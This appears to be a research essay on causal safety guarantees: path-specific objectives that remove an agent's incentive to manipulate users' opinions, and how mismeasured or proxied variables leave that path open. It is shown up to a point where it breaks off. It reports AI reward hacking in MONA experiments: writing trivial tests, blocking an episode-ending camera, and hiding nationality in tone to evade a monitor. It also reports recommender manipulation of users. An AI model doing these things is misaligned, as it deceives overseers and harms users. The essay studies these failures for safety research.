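# Causal safety guarantees when an agent's world model misrepresents the variables it should protect

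## What a path-based guarantee promises and how its variables can be wrong

A path-based safety guarantee is a mathematical result showing that an AI agent's reward gives it no reason to influence some part of the world as a means of earning more reward. Researchers look for such guarantees where nobody knows how to write a good reward for the thing at risk. The usual example is a content recommender, a program that chooses posts for a user and earns reward from clicks. It can earn clicks by learning what the user likes, but also by shifting the user towards tastes that are easier to serve. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose, and they give a person's political beliefs as a likely case. They train the agent on a path-specific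 objective, which counts only the reward that an action brings through causal paths that avoid the delicate part.

The proof concerns a variable in a causal model. A user's opinion is in the user's head, but the model contains only a survey answer, an estimate from clicking behaviour or a pattern of numbers inside a neural network. M denotes the protected variable itself, here the opinion, and M* denotes the version of it in the data or the model. Fairness research also uses "protected" for attributes such as race or gender that must not influence a decision. The concern here is causal influence in the other direction, from the decision to the variable.

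### A recommender with two feeds

Suppose a recommender picks one of two feeds for a user, a neutral one (A = 0) or a persuasive one (A = 1). M is the user's opinion, on a scale where higher numbers mean more attachment to the views that the persuasive feed promotes. Y is engagement, say in minutes a day. Two equations describe the situation:

M = αA + U_M

Y = θA + βM + U_Y

The two U terms stand for everything else that affects opinion and engagement. They average zero and are independent of each other and of the feed. Let α = 2, β = 2 and θ = −1. The persuasive feed raises the opinion by two points, and each point adds two minutes of engagement, but the feed itself reduces engagement by one minute because it is tiresome to read. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = (θ + αβ)A + noise, which is 3A + noise. The persuasive feed increases engagement by three minutes on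 average, so an agent that maximises engagement will choose it. Opinion is a mediator, a variable through which the action affects the outcome.

The pair of equations is a small structural causal model. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) takes its definition of such a model from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model has a set of variables, a function for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and its own random term, and a probability distribution over the random terms, which are independent. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect turns the model into a graph, which may not contain loops.

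The equations run in one direction only, so changing the feed A changes the user's opinion M, but changing the opinion by some other means leaves the feed as it was. To express this, the do-operator do(M = m) replaces the equation for M with the constant m and keeps every other equation. Setting a variable therefore differs from observing it. A user with a strong opinion is more likely to have had the persuasive feed, so observing M = m provides information about A, but setting M = m does not. Y(a) denotes the engagement that would follow under do(A = a).

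### Splitting an effect by its route

The total effect of persuasion is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = 3. To give a guarantee about opinion, we need to know how much of that effect passes through opinion. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) describes this question as the common motive for studying mediators.

One method is to hold the mediator at some chosen level m and vary the action, which yields the controlled direct effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper he first presented in 2001, points to two difficulties. Outside linear models the answer depends on which m one picks. And the method has no counterpart for the indirect effect, since there is no variable one could hold still that would switch off the direct arrow from action to outcome. Pearl's alternative is to hold the mediator at whatever value it would have had, for that same person,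 under a default action ā:

E[Y(a, M(ā))]

The expression is a nested counterfactual, and it reads from the inside out. M(ā) is the opinion this user would have had on the default feed. Y(a, M(ā)) is the engagement of the same user if they saw feed a and yet held the opinion that ā would have left them with. The natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect follow:

NDE = E[Y(a, M(ā))] − E[Y(ā)]

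NIE = E[Y(ā, M(a))] − E[Y(ā)]

With the neutral feed as default, the natural direct effect of persuasion is θ = −1 and the natural indirect effect is αβ = 4. An agent that counts only the direct effect compares −1 for persuasion with 0 for the neutral feed, so it shows the neutral feed. The designer gets the intended behaviour without having to say which opinions are good.

One of Pearl's examples shows why the choice between "controlled" and "natural" direct effects matters. A patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug on this patient is zero, because without the drug the patient would not have taken aspirin. The controlled direct effect, with aspirin fixed at some positive dose, is nonzero. The natural effect is the relevant one for a protected variable, because the designer wants to know what a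 feed would earn if the user's opinion had developed as it would by default, and has no particular value m at which to fix everyone's opinion.

In the example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, −1 + 4 = 3, because the model is linear. Pearl's general identity is that the total effect of moving from ā to a equals the direct effect of that move minus the indirect effect of the reverse move. Suppose the persuasive feed also works better on people who already agree with it, so that the equation for Y gains a term γAM. The direct effect is still −1 and the indirect effect still 4, but the total becomes 3 + 2γ. The extra 2γ arises only if a user both sees the persuasive feed and holds the opinion it produced. An agent that counts only the natural direct effect ignores both this 2γ and the indirect effect of 4.

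Nobody can observe Y(a, M(ā)) when a and ā differ, because that would take the same user, from the same starting point, on both feeds. Analysts have to compute its average from other quantities. Where nothing confounds the three variables, Pearl's formula for the direct effect is

NDE = Σ_m [E(Y | a, m) − E(Y | ā, m)] · P(m | ā)

The formula compares the two feeds among users with the same opinion, then averages over the opinions that the default feed would have produced. Deriving it from the nested counterfactual requires independence assumptions that no experiment can fully check, and *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) describes the practice as somewhat controversial in the health sciences for that reason. ("Pure" is the older name for "natural".) A simpler problem, and a more important one for what follows, is that the formula produces a number from any column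 of data that an analyst supplies as m, whether or not the column records the opinion.

### Routes that share a variable

With more than one mediator, "direct" and "indirect" are too coarse, so Pearl generalises them to path-specific effects. Given a chosen set of arrows, each variable receives the new value of a cause along those arrows and the default value along all others. The path-specific effect is the total effect in this altered model. The natural direct effect is the special case in which only the arrow from A to Y is chosen.

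Some of these effects cannot be identified by any experiment. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out which ones in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, using the AIDS drug AZT as an example. In their graph, AZT affects survival directly and can also cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival directly and also leads doctors to give antibiotics, which affect survival too. Isolating the effect of AZT with antibiotics kept at the level they would have had without it requires pneumonia to take its with-AZT value on its direct route to survival and its without-AZT value on the route through antibiotics. They call such a variable a recanting witness. In general, it is a variable that the action affects and that lies on both a permitted and a forbidden path. In the recommender, time spent in the app could be one, because it adds to engagement directly and also gives the feed longer to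 influence the user's opinion.

The proof compares two models of a yes-or-no response among three equally common types of people. In the first model, the action changes one type's response from no to yes and the other two types' responses from yes to no. In the second, one type always responds yes, one always responds no, and the action changes the third type's response from yes to no. An experiment gives the same result in both cases, with two thirds of people responding yes without the action and one third with it. But the action moves a third of people from no to yes in the first model and nobody in the second. A path-specific effect with a recanting witness depends on this kind of fact about how the same person would respond with and without the action. Avin and colleagues prove that experiments can determine the effect when there is no such witness and the random terms are independent.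 They also note that linear models avoid the problem even with a witness, so the two-feed example is easier than most real cases.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reformulates the theory without nested counterfactuals, in terms that future randomised trials could test. This approach and the counterfactual one are closely related except when there is a recanting witness, so Pearl's notation is not the only source of the difficulty.

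### When an agent has a reason to control a variable

So far, A has been an action that someone compares with another. Describing an agent requires a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph that marks some nodes as decisions and others as utilities. A decision node has no equation until the agent's policy supplies one, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of the utilities.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use such diagrams to define the instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive on a variable X when, under every optimal policy, its expected utility would be different if X alone behaved as though the agent had made some other decision. In the two-feed example, the optimal policy is to persuade, which has an expected utility of 3. If the opinion had behaved as it does under the neutral feed, the same policy would get −1, so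 the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the opinion. Carey and colleagues point out that, in the terms of mediation analysis, the incentive exists when some alternative decision has a nonzero natural indirect effect on utility through X under every optimal policy.

*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, illustrates an incentive on a variable X by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, there is an incentive on X.

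Testing for an instrumental control incentive requires only the graph. A diagram admits such an incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility, so utility stays the same when X behaves as it would under another decision. If there is a path, the incentive appears in a model where every variable along the path copies its predecessor and all others are zero. A path therefore shows only that some model with this graph has the incentive, while the absence of a path shows that none does, whatever the equations and their parameters. This makes the test attractive as a safety tool, because a designer who can cut the path need not know α or β.

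The promise is narrower than it may sound. The test shows whether an incentive exists, not how strong it is, a limitation that Carey (2024) singles out in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. If β falls to a quarter in the example, persuasion loses half a minute overall, and the agent shows the neutral feed. The incentive on opinion still exists by the definition, because an opinion moved as the persuasive feed would move it would still be worth half a minute. The guarantee also covers only influence that serves the reward. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent with no incentive on the delicate variable may still change it systematically as a side effect of pursuing something else.

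Farquhar and colleagues also state that an analysis of this kind is relative to the model for which the agent is optimal, a condition that matters more for mismeasured variables. They take a graph whose nodes the designer chose, cut the arrows into the delicate variable, train the agent to do well in the resulting model, and read the agent's incentives off the graph.

### Three faults in the variable

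The mildest fault is a noisy reading, where the designer has M* = M + error. M* measures the right variable, but inexactly, perhaps because users answer an opinion survey carelessly or because a program that reads opinions from comments sometimes misses a joke. Farquhar and colleagues list observation among the practical obstacles to their method, which needs at least a partial view of the protected state, and say this can be hard to get for beliefs.

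A proxy is a different quantity that stands in for M. Suppose the record lists the accounts a user follows. People tend to follow those they agree with, so the list correlates with opinion, but they also follow friends and football clubs, and a feed can change a user's opinion without changing the list. Repeated surveys would average out careless answers, but repeated readings of the list would not bring it closer to the user's opinion. Carey and colleagues write that the lack of an incentive on a variable is meaningful in practice only if no variables act as proxies for one another. Otherwise, an incentive on one can produce the same decisions as an incentive on the other.

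This can easily happen in their own recommender. They propose to reward it for the clicks a model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that it gains no reward from changing those opinions. But if the click model learned from users whose opinions were shifting as they read, its predictions already include the effect of those shifts. To avoid this, they suggest a model that treats posts as independent of one another, or one that learns from users who each saw a single post. One question that Everitt and colleagues still list as open is when a system has an incentive to use an observation as a proxy for another variable.

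The remaining kind of fault is an error in the graph itself. The designer may have left the variable out, merged it with another or put it in the wrong place. If the designer leaves out opinion, M, the example's two equations reduce to Y = 3A + noise. This model predicts engagement under each feed exactly as well as the full model, but it has no path through opinion. The graphical test therefore detects no problem, the whole gain of three minutes counts as direct, and an agent that is optimal for this model persuades users.

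Carey gives an even simpler pair of models. In both, a decision D sets W = D. The utility is U = W + D in the first model and U = 2D in the second, so only the first has an arrow from W to U and an instrumental control incentive on W. The two models produce the same joint distribution of D, W and U under every policy. No log of past behaviour, however long, can therefore distinguish them, but an experiment that set W directly would.

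Merging variables causes a different problem. In the recommender simulation that Farquhar and colleagues use, preferences are delicate, while loyalty to the service is something the program may fairly build by serving people well. A graph with one node for "state of the user" cannot separate the two, so the designer must either stop the agent from counting the loyalty it earns or leave preferences unprotected. Misplacement might occur if a designer draws opinion as a fixed trait that affects engagement but that the feed cannot change. The arrow from A to M is then missing and the test passes. If the designer then estimates the feed's effect by simply comparing users on the two feeds, all three minutes again count as direct. Farquhar and colleagues concede that choosing the nodes is difficult in real settings, where "it is unclear how to carve up reality".

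A common measure for these cases is the residual path effect, r, the part of the effect through M that the model wrongly counts as direct. The agent then estimates the direct effect as −1 + r, and it switches to persuasion once r exceeds 1 minute, a quarter of the four-minute effect through M. If the model leaves M out, it counts all four minutes as direct.

### The designer's error and the agent's error

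Any of these faults can occur in the designer's specification or in the agent's own model. The specification consists of the graph, the mark on the node to protect, and the procedure that computes the training reward. The agent's model is whatever it has learned about how the world works. The specification can be wrong even when the agent's model is excellent. If the training reward subtracts only the effects that pass through the follow list, an agent with an accurate model of people will use it to discover that changing their minds still increases its reward. The reverse can happen when the objective relies on the agent's own forecasts, in which case the designer names the right variable but the agent estimates the wrong quantity for it.

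It can be hard to tell which of the two has happened. Carey observes that building a path-specific objective requires either the agent's causal model of the manipulation or knowledge of how users' preferences would evolve if left alone. Most leading systems in 2024 did not use explicit causal models. When an agent does have causal knowledge, that knowledge may be spread over thousands or millions of weights, where a designer can neither read it easily nor correct it.

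The distinction also affects what we can say about the agent's intentions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Carey defines intent in a model that represents the agent's beliefs. By that standard, an agent whose beliefs contain no variable for opinion cannot intend to change opinions, even if it changes them every day and its reward depends on doing so.

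The theorem still holds even when M* is a flawed measurement of M. If the designer has cut every path to M*, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on M* in the model for which it is optimal. But users have no stake in M*. The designer hopes to evaluate E[Y(a, M(ā))] but actually evaluates E[Y(a, M*(ā))], and the theorem does not bound the difference. What the result implies about M, if anything, depends on how M and M* are related, and establishing that requires facts about people and measurements from outside the proof.

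## The view that removing the path from the objective is enough

One response to the gap between M and M* is that safety depends on never rewarding the agent for moving M, rather than on reading M accurately. A designer can do this without knowing much about M. Farquhar and colleagues make the best case for this view. They call writing down which user preferences are desirable an "unenviable task" and would rather build an agent that has "no systematic incentive to manipulate people's preferences at all".

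### Delicate, robust and stable states

A delicate state is both manipulable and subtle, where subtle means that a reward for it is hard to specify. The difficulty can arise in several ways. There may be no defensible ranking of the possible states, as with political opinions, or the designers may have a ranking in mind that nobody trusts them to write down. If the state is the hardware that computes the reward, an agent that alters it also alters the penalty for doing so. The law may forbid a reward, as when a trading program could profit by pushing a market price. A designer may also leave the state out of the reward to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law without regard to its political consequences.

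Removing the incentive makes such a state safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that an agent acting for other reasons is unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be like this, since most people can think for themselves while influences pull them in many directions. They admit that stability is hard to prove, because a single harmful example refutes it and the case for it is always empirical and a matter of degree.

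The method first splits the state of the world at each time step into a delicate part, here called M, and a robust part, S, for which the designer trusts the reward. M and S affect each other from one step to the next, so deleting M from the reward formula is not enough, because the agent could still change M in order to change S.

### The objective, step by step

Training evaluates a candidate action a as follows:

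1. Choose a default action ā, and a policy for the agent's later actions.
2. Predict how M would develop under ā.
3. Put the predicted values in M's place wherever M affects the reward or the robust state, whatever a is.
4. Let a have all its other effects, add up the reward, and prefer the action with the highest total.

The result is the nested counterfactual E[Y(a, M(ā))], where Y is now the total reward over all steps. By Proposition 1 in the paper, the graph that remains after the cut admits no instrumental control incentive on M, and the path-specific effect of a equals the reward under a with M at its default, apart from a constant that is the same for every action.

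From the present step onwards, the proof cuts every arrow into M from the agent's actions and the robust state. In the cut model, no path leads from the decision to M, so M carries no incentive under the graphical test. The path-specific effect equals the total effect in this model, where each function that took M as an input takes M(ā) instead. That total effect is the reward minus a constant, which is the reward under the default action. An agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective in the real environment is therefore optimal for ordinary reward in the cut model, so it has the incentives of that model.

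Koen Holtman gives a simple case where this changes behaviour, in a comment under *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a post that criticises the approach. A recommender picks five posts, and the user sees a link to the next one at the bottom of each. The user initially follows 50% of links to cat posts and 40% of links to panda posts. Opening one panda post makes the user fond enough of pandas to follow every later panda link. Five panda posts produce two clicks on average and five cat posts about 0.97, so an ordinary agent shows pandas. If the agent's objective holds the user's taste at its original value, the expected total for pandas falls to about 0.66 clicks, and the agent shows cats.

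### Errors in the forecast and errors in the label

Predicting M(ā) is the hard step, and the view is most useful there. Farquhar and colleagues concede that their estimates of the default will sometimes be inaccurate. But "they all remove the ICI [instrumental control incentive] on the delicate state", because none of them leaves a path from the action to M in the model used for training.

The two-feed example shows how strong this claim is. Let m̂ be the designer's forecast of the user's opinion under the neutral feed. The objective becomes

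E[Y(a, m̂)] = θa + βm̂ = −a + 2m̂

The term 2m̂ is the same for both feeds, so whether the designer forecasts an opinion of 0, 3 or 50, the persuasive feed scores one minute lower and the agent shows the neutral feed.

Forecast errors matter if the persuasive feed works better on people who already agree with it. With the interaction term γAM and γ = 0.5, the advantage of persuasion is −1 + 0.5m̂. The true default opinion averages 0, so the agent should choose the neutral feed. A forecast of m̂ = 3 raises the advantage to +0.5, so the agent chooses persuasion and opinions move by two points. A bad forecast can therefore harm users even though the agent has no incentive to change their opinions as a means to reward. It would make the same choice if the feed left opinions untouched.

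The proof does not cover forecast errors in which m̂ depends on the action or on anything the action affects. Suppose the designer takes m̂ from a survey that users answer after seeing the feed, so that m̂ = δa. The residual path effect r is then 2δ minutes, so the advantage of persuasion is −1 + 2δ, and the agent persuades once δ exceeds 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues state the condition explicitly, but it is easier to violate than it looks, because most records of what people think come from people who are already using the product.

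None of this helps if the designer has protected the follow list and left opinion among the robust variables. Training then holds the list at its default, perhaps with a perfect forecast, while the feed keeps its full effect through opinion. The objective is 3a plus a constant, so the agent persuades users. Both parts of Proposition 1 are true of the follow list. In this example, users' opinions shift by two points even if the forecast for the follow list is perfect, whereas protecting opinion prevents the shift even with a forecast that is off by fifty points.

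An example in *The Reasons that Agents Act* has the same structure. Louis plans to kill his uncle, drives nervously to his uncle's house, and runs over a pedestrian who, unknown to Louis, is his uncle. Louis's model has separate nodes for the two. A designer who worked from that model and protected the node "uncle" would leave the node "pedestrian" unprotected, even though it represents the same man.

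The proof also covers delicate variables that the agent cannot observe, provided that the cut blocks the paths to them. But the agent can then no longer compute its objective. Only a designer who knows the values of those variables can compute it, and if the variables are opinions, there may be no such designer.

### Which default to impute

Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to produce the imputed value. Ordinary training appears in the last row for comparison.

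| Baseline | Value put in M's place | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Forecast of M under a trusted default policy | A simulation of the whole system |
| State | Forecast from a rule for how M changes over time | Knowledge of M's usual course |
| Fixed | M as it stands when the agent decides | A record of M, and little expected change |
| None (ordinary training) | M as the agent's own policy would make it | Nothing extra, but the incentive stays |

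They regard the policy baseline as the most principled and the other two as heuristics for designers who cannot simulate the system. The choice of baseline affects behaviour. With a fixed baseline, a recommender that plans a month ahead chooses posts for the opinions the user holds today, even if those opinions would have changed anyway. But all three baselines need M itself, as a record, a rule or part of a simulator. They share the same assumption about what M is, although they are based on different guesses about how it changes.

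Once the agent plans over more than one step, no experiment can show which forecast is right. Today's post affects a user's loyalty to the service. Loyalty brings clicks directly, which the designer permits. It also brings the user back to read more posts, which shift the user's preferences and so bring more clicks, a route the designer wants to exclude. Loyalty is a recanting witness because it lies on both routes. In a simulator, the designer can run both versions with the same random draws. With real users, the designer must make further assumptions about how the same person would have behaved in both cases. Carey points to one such set of assumptions in work by Carroll and colleagues, which lets an analyst infer hidden preferences from gradual shifts in behaviour over long sequences. The method would hardly be usable outside simulations without the claim that rough estimates are good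 enough.

### Two experiments

In the paper's small demonstration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route always works and gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns no reward in itself but clears the short route. An ordinary agent does this, takes the short route and collects 10. Farquhar and colleagues also score each agent on an "oracle" return, which the agents never see and which subtracts 11 for pushing the person. The ordinary agent's oracle return is −1.

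The path-specific agent evaluates its options with the person's position fixed at "on the path". The short way then has no value and barging gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way, for a return of 1 on both measures. In a variant, the agent takes a random action 10% of the time and so sometimes barges by accident. When that happens, the person is already in the river, so the agent uses the short way. Its average return is 1.43, and 0.9 on the oracle measure. People may disagree about whether this behaviour is desirable, but it shows that the agent responds to changes in the delicate state without trying to cause them.

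The larger experiment uses a recommender simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The delicate state is a table of preferences, which gives the probability that each type of user clicks on each type of article. Users who click become more loyal and return more often, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. Small neural networks choose the articles. The simulation runs for 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps the most successful networks replace the least successful. This favours networks that have made their users more predictable. The policy baseline uses hypothetical random recommendations, the state baseline assumes that each user's favourite topic grows slightly more popular at every step, and the fixed baseline keeps the original preferences.

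Over 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty grew as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Even a recommender that picks articles at random causes some drift, because users in this simulation grow to like anything they see. An accurate recommender causes more because it shows the same topics more often. The simulated users are not stable in the paper's sense, and removing the incentive could not make them stable.

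In both experiments, the training procedure reads the delicate state directly from the simulator. The experiments are therefore good evidence about what happens when that state is labeled exactly right, but they don't test what happens when it is mislabeled.

### Systematic influence without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues count the remaining drift as a side effect. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue that the influence can be more systematic than "side effect" suggests. They consider a mobile game in which a program chooses opponents for players and earns money when players buy items. The program can pair a newcomer with a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon. The newcomer loses, attributes the loss to the weapon, and buys one. To prevent this, the designer protects the player's ranking of the weapons and trains the program on the purchases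 the player would make with the original ranking.

The protection succeeds if the expensive weapon is a flashy sword that works no better than a plain one. A newcomer learns the same thing from either opponent, which is that swords are useful. With the ranking held at its original value, the program predicts that the newcomer will buy the cheaper sword, so it gains nothing from the manipulative match.

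But suppose the expensive weapon is a flashy mace. A newcomer who loses to a mace starts to overrate maces and to learn how to use one. Ranking and knowledge always change together, so no player in the data has the new knowledge with the old ranking, yet the program has to evaluate that combination. It may have learned that purchases follow the ranking, and then the protection works. It may equally have learned that they follow knowledge, and then it keeps promoting the mace as if there were no protection.

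The same thing happens in the two-feed example if opinions respond to the feed with no random variation, so that M = 2A for every user. Then every equation of the form

Y = (3 − 2b)A + bM

fits the data equally well, whatever the number b. Setting M to its default of 0 gives persuasion an estimated direct effect of 3 − 2b. The true value, b = 2, yields −1. But b = 0 yields 3, and the agent persuades for any b below 1.5. In this case the designer has protected the right variable and imputed the right default, and the training model has no path from the feed to opinion. The mistake is in the estimate of how much engagement each variable produces.

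Some random variation in opinions would let an analyst determine b with enough data. Armstrong and Gorman doubt that this would make the method work in practice, because the people who supply the missing combination may be unusual. Their example is an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The program would then base its treatment of every player on this artist.

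Everitt replied under the post that the lack of a control incentive had never meant a variable was safe from influence. He said that he and his co-authors had added "instrumental" to the name to make this clear. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable.

Farquhar and colleagues seem to be discussing a different case from Holtman's. In their example, the post that most interests a user also radicalises them. Every estimate can be correct, and the agent would choose the same post if it left the user unchanged, so the residual path effect is zero. With the mace, the agent chooses the manipulative match only because the estimate for knowledge wrongly includes part of the ranking's effect, so the residual path effect is positive. A protected state that is stable under undirected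 influence would keep the user safe in the first case, but it may not withstand the second, where the agent is still selecting for changes in that state. Holtman also proposes holding knowledge at its original value. This closes the gap if the designer knows that knowledge is the variable responsible, but each additional variable held fixed leaves the program fewer legitimate ways to earn money.

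Carey defines an impact incentive to capture side effects. It exists when every optimal policy moves a variable by more than a chosen distance from its value under a baseline policy. A graph admits an impact incentive whenever the decision affects both the variable and the utility, even along separate paths. A designer can penalise the distance but must choose the correct variable, as with the path-specific objective. The penalty also makes the variable part of the agent's utility, which gives the agent an instrumental control incentive to keep it near the baseline. Carey recommends the path-specific objective when the concern is manipulation and users may freely develop new interests, and the penalty when the designer wants no drift at all, for instance because politically motivated people are supplying extremist posts.

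### Earlier proposals with the same split

Several older proposals are versions of this objective. The recommender in *Agent Incentives* earns reward for the clicks predicted by a frozen model of the user's preferences, which amounts to a fixed baseline. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a remedy for agents that might alter their own reward function. This remedy, the counterfactual reward function, scores the agent by the reward function that would exist if a different policy had been acting, so the policy baseline applies to the reward function instead of to opinions. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), the agent takes one action and receives feedback on another, sampled separately, so corrupting the feedback does not favour the action that corrupted it.

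All of these methods depend on someone specifying which variables to protect. A frozen preference model protects whatever it represents as preference. If it represents a user's mood or habits elsewhere, the agent can still benefit from changing them. Counterfactual reward functions and decoupled approval protect the process that produces the reward, so they protect a user's opinions only to the extent that those opinions act through that process. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* also leaves aside the more general problem of a reward that was wrong from the start. The variables to protect are fairly easy to identify in reward tampering, because engineers built the reward process, but harder to identify for users' opinions, which engineers did not build.

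Even a correctly drawn diagram may not show whether a recommender adapts to how people can be influenced. *Discovering Agents* (2022) examines the frozen preference model and finds that the same graph supports opposite conclusions. If engineers fitted the click model to past user data, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommender's policy. The recommender would then be adapting to how people can be influenced, even though the graph contains no path from its decision through influenced opinion to its reward. Obtaining the click model in a different way can remove this adaptation without changing the graph. The paper proposes trusting the graph only if the equations for all variables other than the decisions are independent, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged.

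The same paper advises designers to include only variables they know both how to measure and how to set by intervention. A follow list easily meets that standard but an opinion barely does, so sound modelling practice may lead a designer to use the follow list as a proxy for the opinion.

### Cutting by time instead of by content

Some recent work still takes the labels as given. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to build incentives into long-lived personal assistants, describes the analysis in *Agent Incentives* as showing what an agent has an incentive to do "given a causal graph".

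Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use the theory in a way that asks for less. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards. Under MONA, each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later:

π(s) = argmax [r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)]

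Here π(s) is the action chosen in state s, r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval. They use the same graphical test to prove that the agent has a control incentive on the current state, the current reward and the current approval, but on no later state or reward. The designer doesn't have to specify which later variables are delicate, because the cut removes the incentive on all of them.

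The MONA paper tests its method on three tasks, two of them with versions of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but so trivial that a faulty program would pass them. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a held-out set. In a small grid world, an agent that planned far enough ahead learned to collect a reward twice by blocking the camera that was supposed to end the episode, but the MONA agent did not.

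The loan task is the most directly relevant to labels. The model rewrote a loan application and then decided on it from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the synthetic data, the right decision always agreed with nationality but agreed with the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, but changing only the stated nationality sharply reduced its performance. It had learned to describe the same finances in a more doubtful tone for some nationalities. Nationality is information the model must not use, rather than something it might change, but the fault is familiar. The monitor checked for explicit mentions, and the model conveyed nationality through tone. With MONA, the model's decisions ignored nationality, and it scored about as well as is possible without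 that information. MONA did not reward the rewriting step for making the later decision more accurate, so training gave the model no incentive to hide a signal in the text, and nobody had to list the ways it could do so.

In exchange, the designer has to decide where a step ends. If a persuasive feed changes an opinion and earns the extra engagement within one step, the whole four-minute effect stays in the objective, but if the engagement arrives a week later, MONA removes the effect without anyone measuring an opinion. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that their method does not prevent single-step faults, such as a chatbot agreeing with whatever its user believes, and that the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer who grants approval. MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise as good.

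The approval must also not depend on what actually happens later. One version of the loan task replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of passing the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the decision model. The agent could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality after all.

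## The view that a mismeasured variable leaves part of the path open

Epidemiologists have long faced a version of this problem. They often want to know how much of an effect runs through a mediator, such as how much of the link between childhood poverty and adult distress runs through adult income, but their measurements of the mediator are usually poor. When they adjust for a poor measurement, they count part of the mediated effect as direct. If the same holds for agents, a path-specific objective subtracts only the part of the path that the measurement captures, and the agent still earns reward through the rest.

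*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) traces the argument to the psychologists Judd and Kenny in 1981. Noise in a predictor weakens its estimated coefficient, so the estimated indirect effect is too small. The total effect stays the same, so the missing part is counted in the direct effect. *Quantification of Bias in Direct Effects Estimates* (Le Cessie and co-authors, 2012) gives formulas for the size of the error in direct effects. VanderWeele, Valeri and others extended the formulas to indirect effects and to cases where the action changes the mediator's effect on the outcome.

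### How noise moves the effect

Suppose the designer of the two-feed recommender records opinion with a survey, so that M* = M + ε. The error ε averages zero and is independent of the feed, the opinion and everything else that affects engagement. Epidemiologists call such an error nondifferential, because it does not depend on the action or the outcome once the true value is given. (A feed that changes how people answer the survey would break this assumption.) The reliability of the survey is

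ρ = Var(U_M) / [Var(U_M) + Var(ε)]

This is the share of the variation in answers, among users on the same feed, that comes from real differences in opinion. The designer now estimates the direct and indirect effects with M* in place of M:

1. Among users on one feed, a one-point difference in answers reflects on average only ρ points of opinion. Each point on the survey therefore predicts ρβ minutes of engagement instead of β.
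2. The persuasive feed raises the average answer by α, just as it raises the average opinion, because the errors cancel out.
3. The apparent indirect effect is therefore ραβ.
4. The total effect compares average engagement on the two feeds and makes no use of the survey, so it is still θ + αβ.
5. Subtracting gives an apparent direct effect of θ + (1 − ρ)αβ.

The residual path effect is r = (1 − ρ)αβ. In the example, the apparent direct effect is −1 + 4(1 − ρ) minutes.

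| Reliability ρ | Apparent indirect effect | Apparent direct effect | Feed the agent shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | −1.0 | Neutral |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | −0.6 | Neutral |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | −0.2 | Neutral |
| 0.75 | 3.0 | 0 | Either |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | +0.2 | Persuasive |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.0 | Persuasive |

The agent starts to persuade users once ρ falls below 0.75.

Suppose ρ = 0.5, opinions and errors are normally distributed, and a group of users on each feed scored 1 on the survey. Opinions on the neutral feed average 0, so a score of 1 there is probably partly error, and these users' true opinions average 0.5. Opinions on the persuasive feed average 2, so a score of 1 there is probably too low, and the true average is 1.5. The two groups' opinions therefore differ by one point on average, but the designer believes they are the same. That point is worth two minutes of engagement, which the designer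 attributes to the feed itself.

The threshold depends on how much the agent gains through the forbidden path. For negative θ and positive αβ, the agent persuades when ρ < 1 + θ/(αβ). If persuasion added twenty minutes through opinion instead of four, the survey would need a reliability above 0.95 to prevent it. If the persuasive feed were no more tiresome than the neutral one, so that θ = 0, any noise in the survey would lead the agent to persuade.

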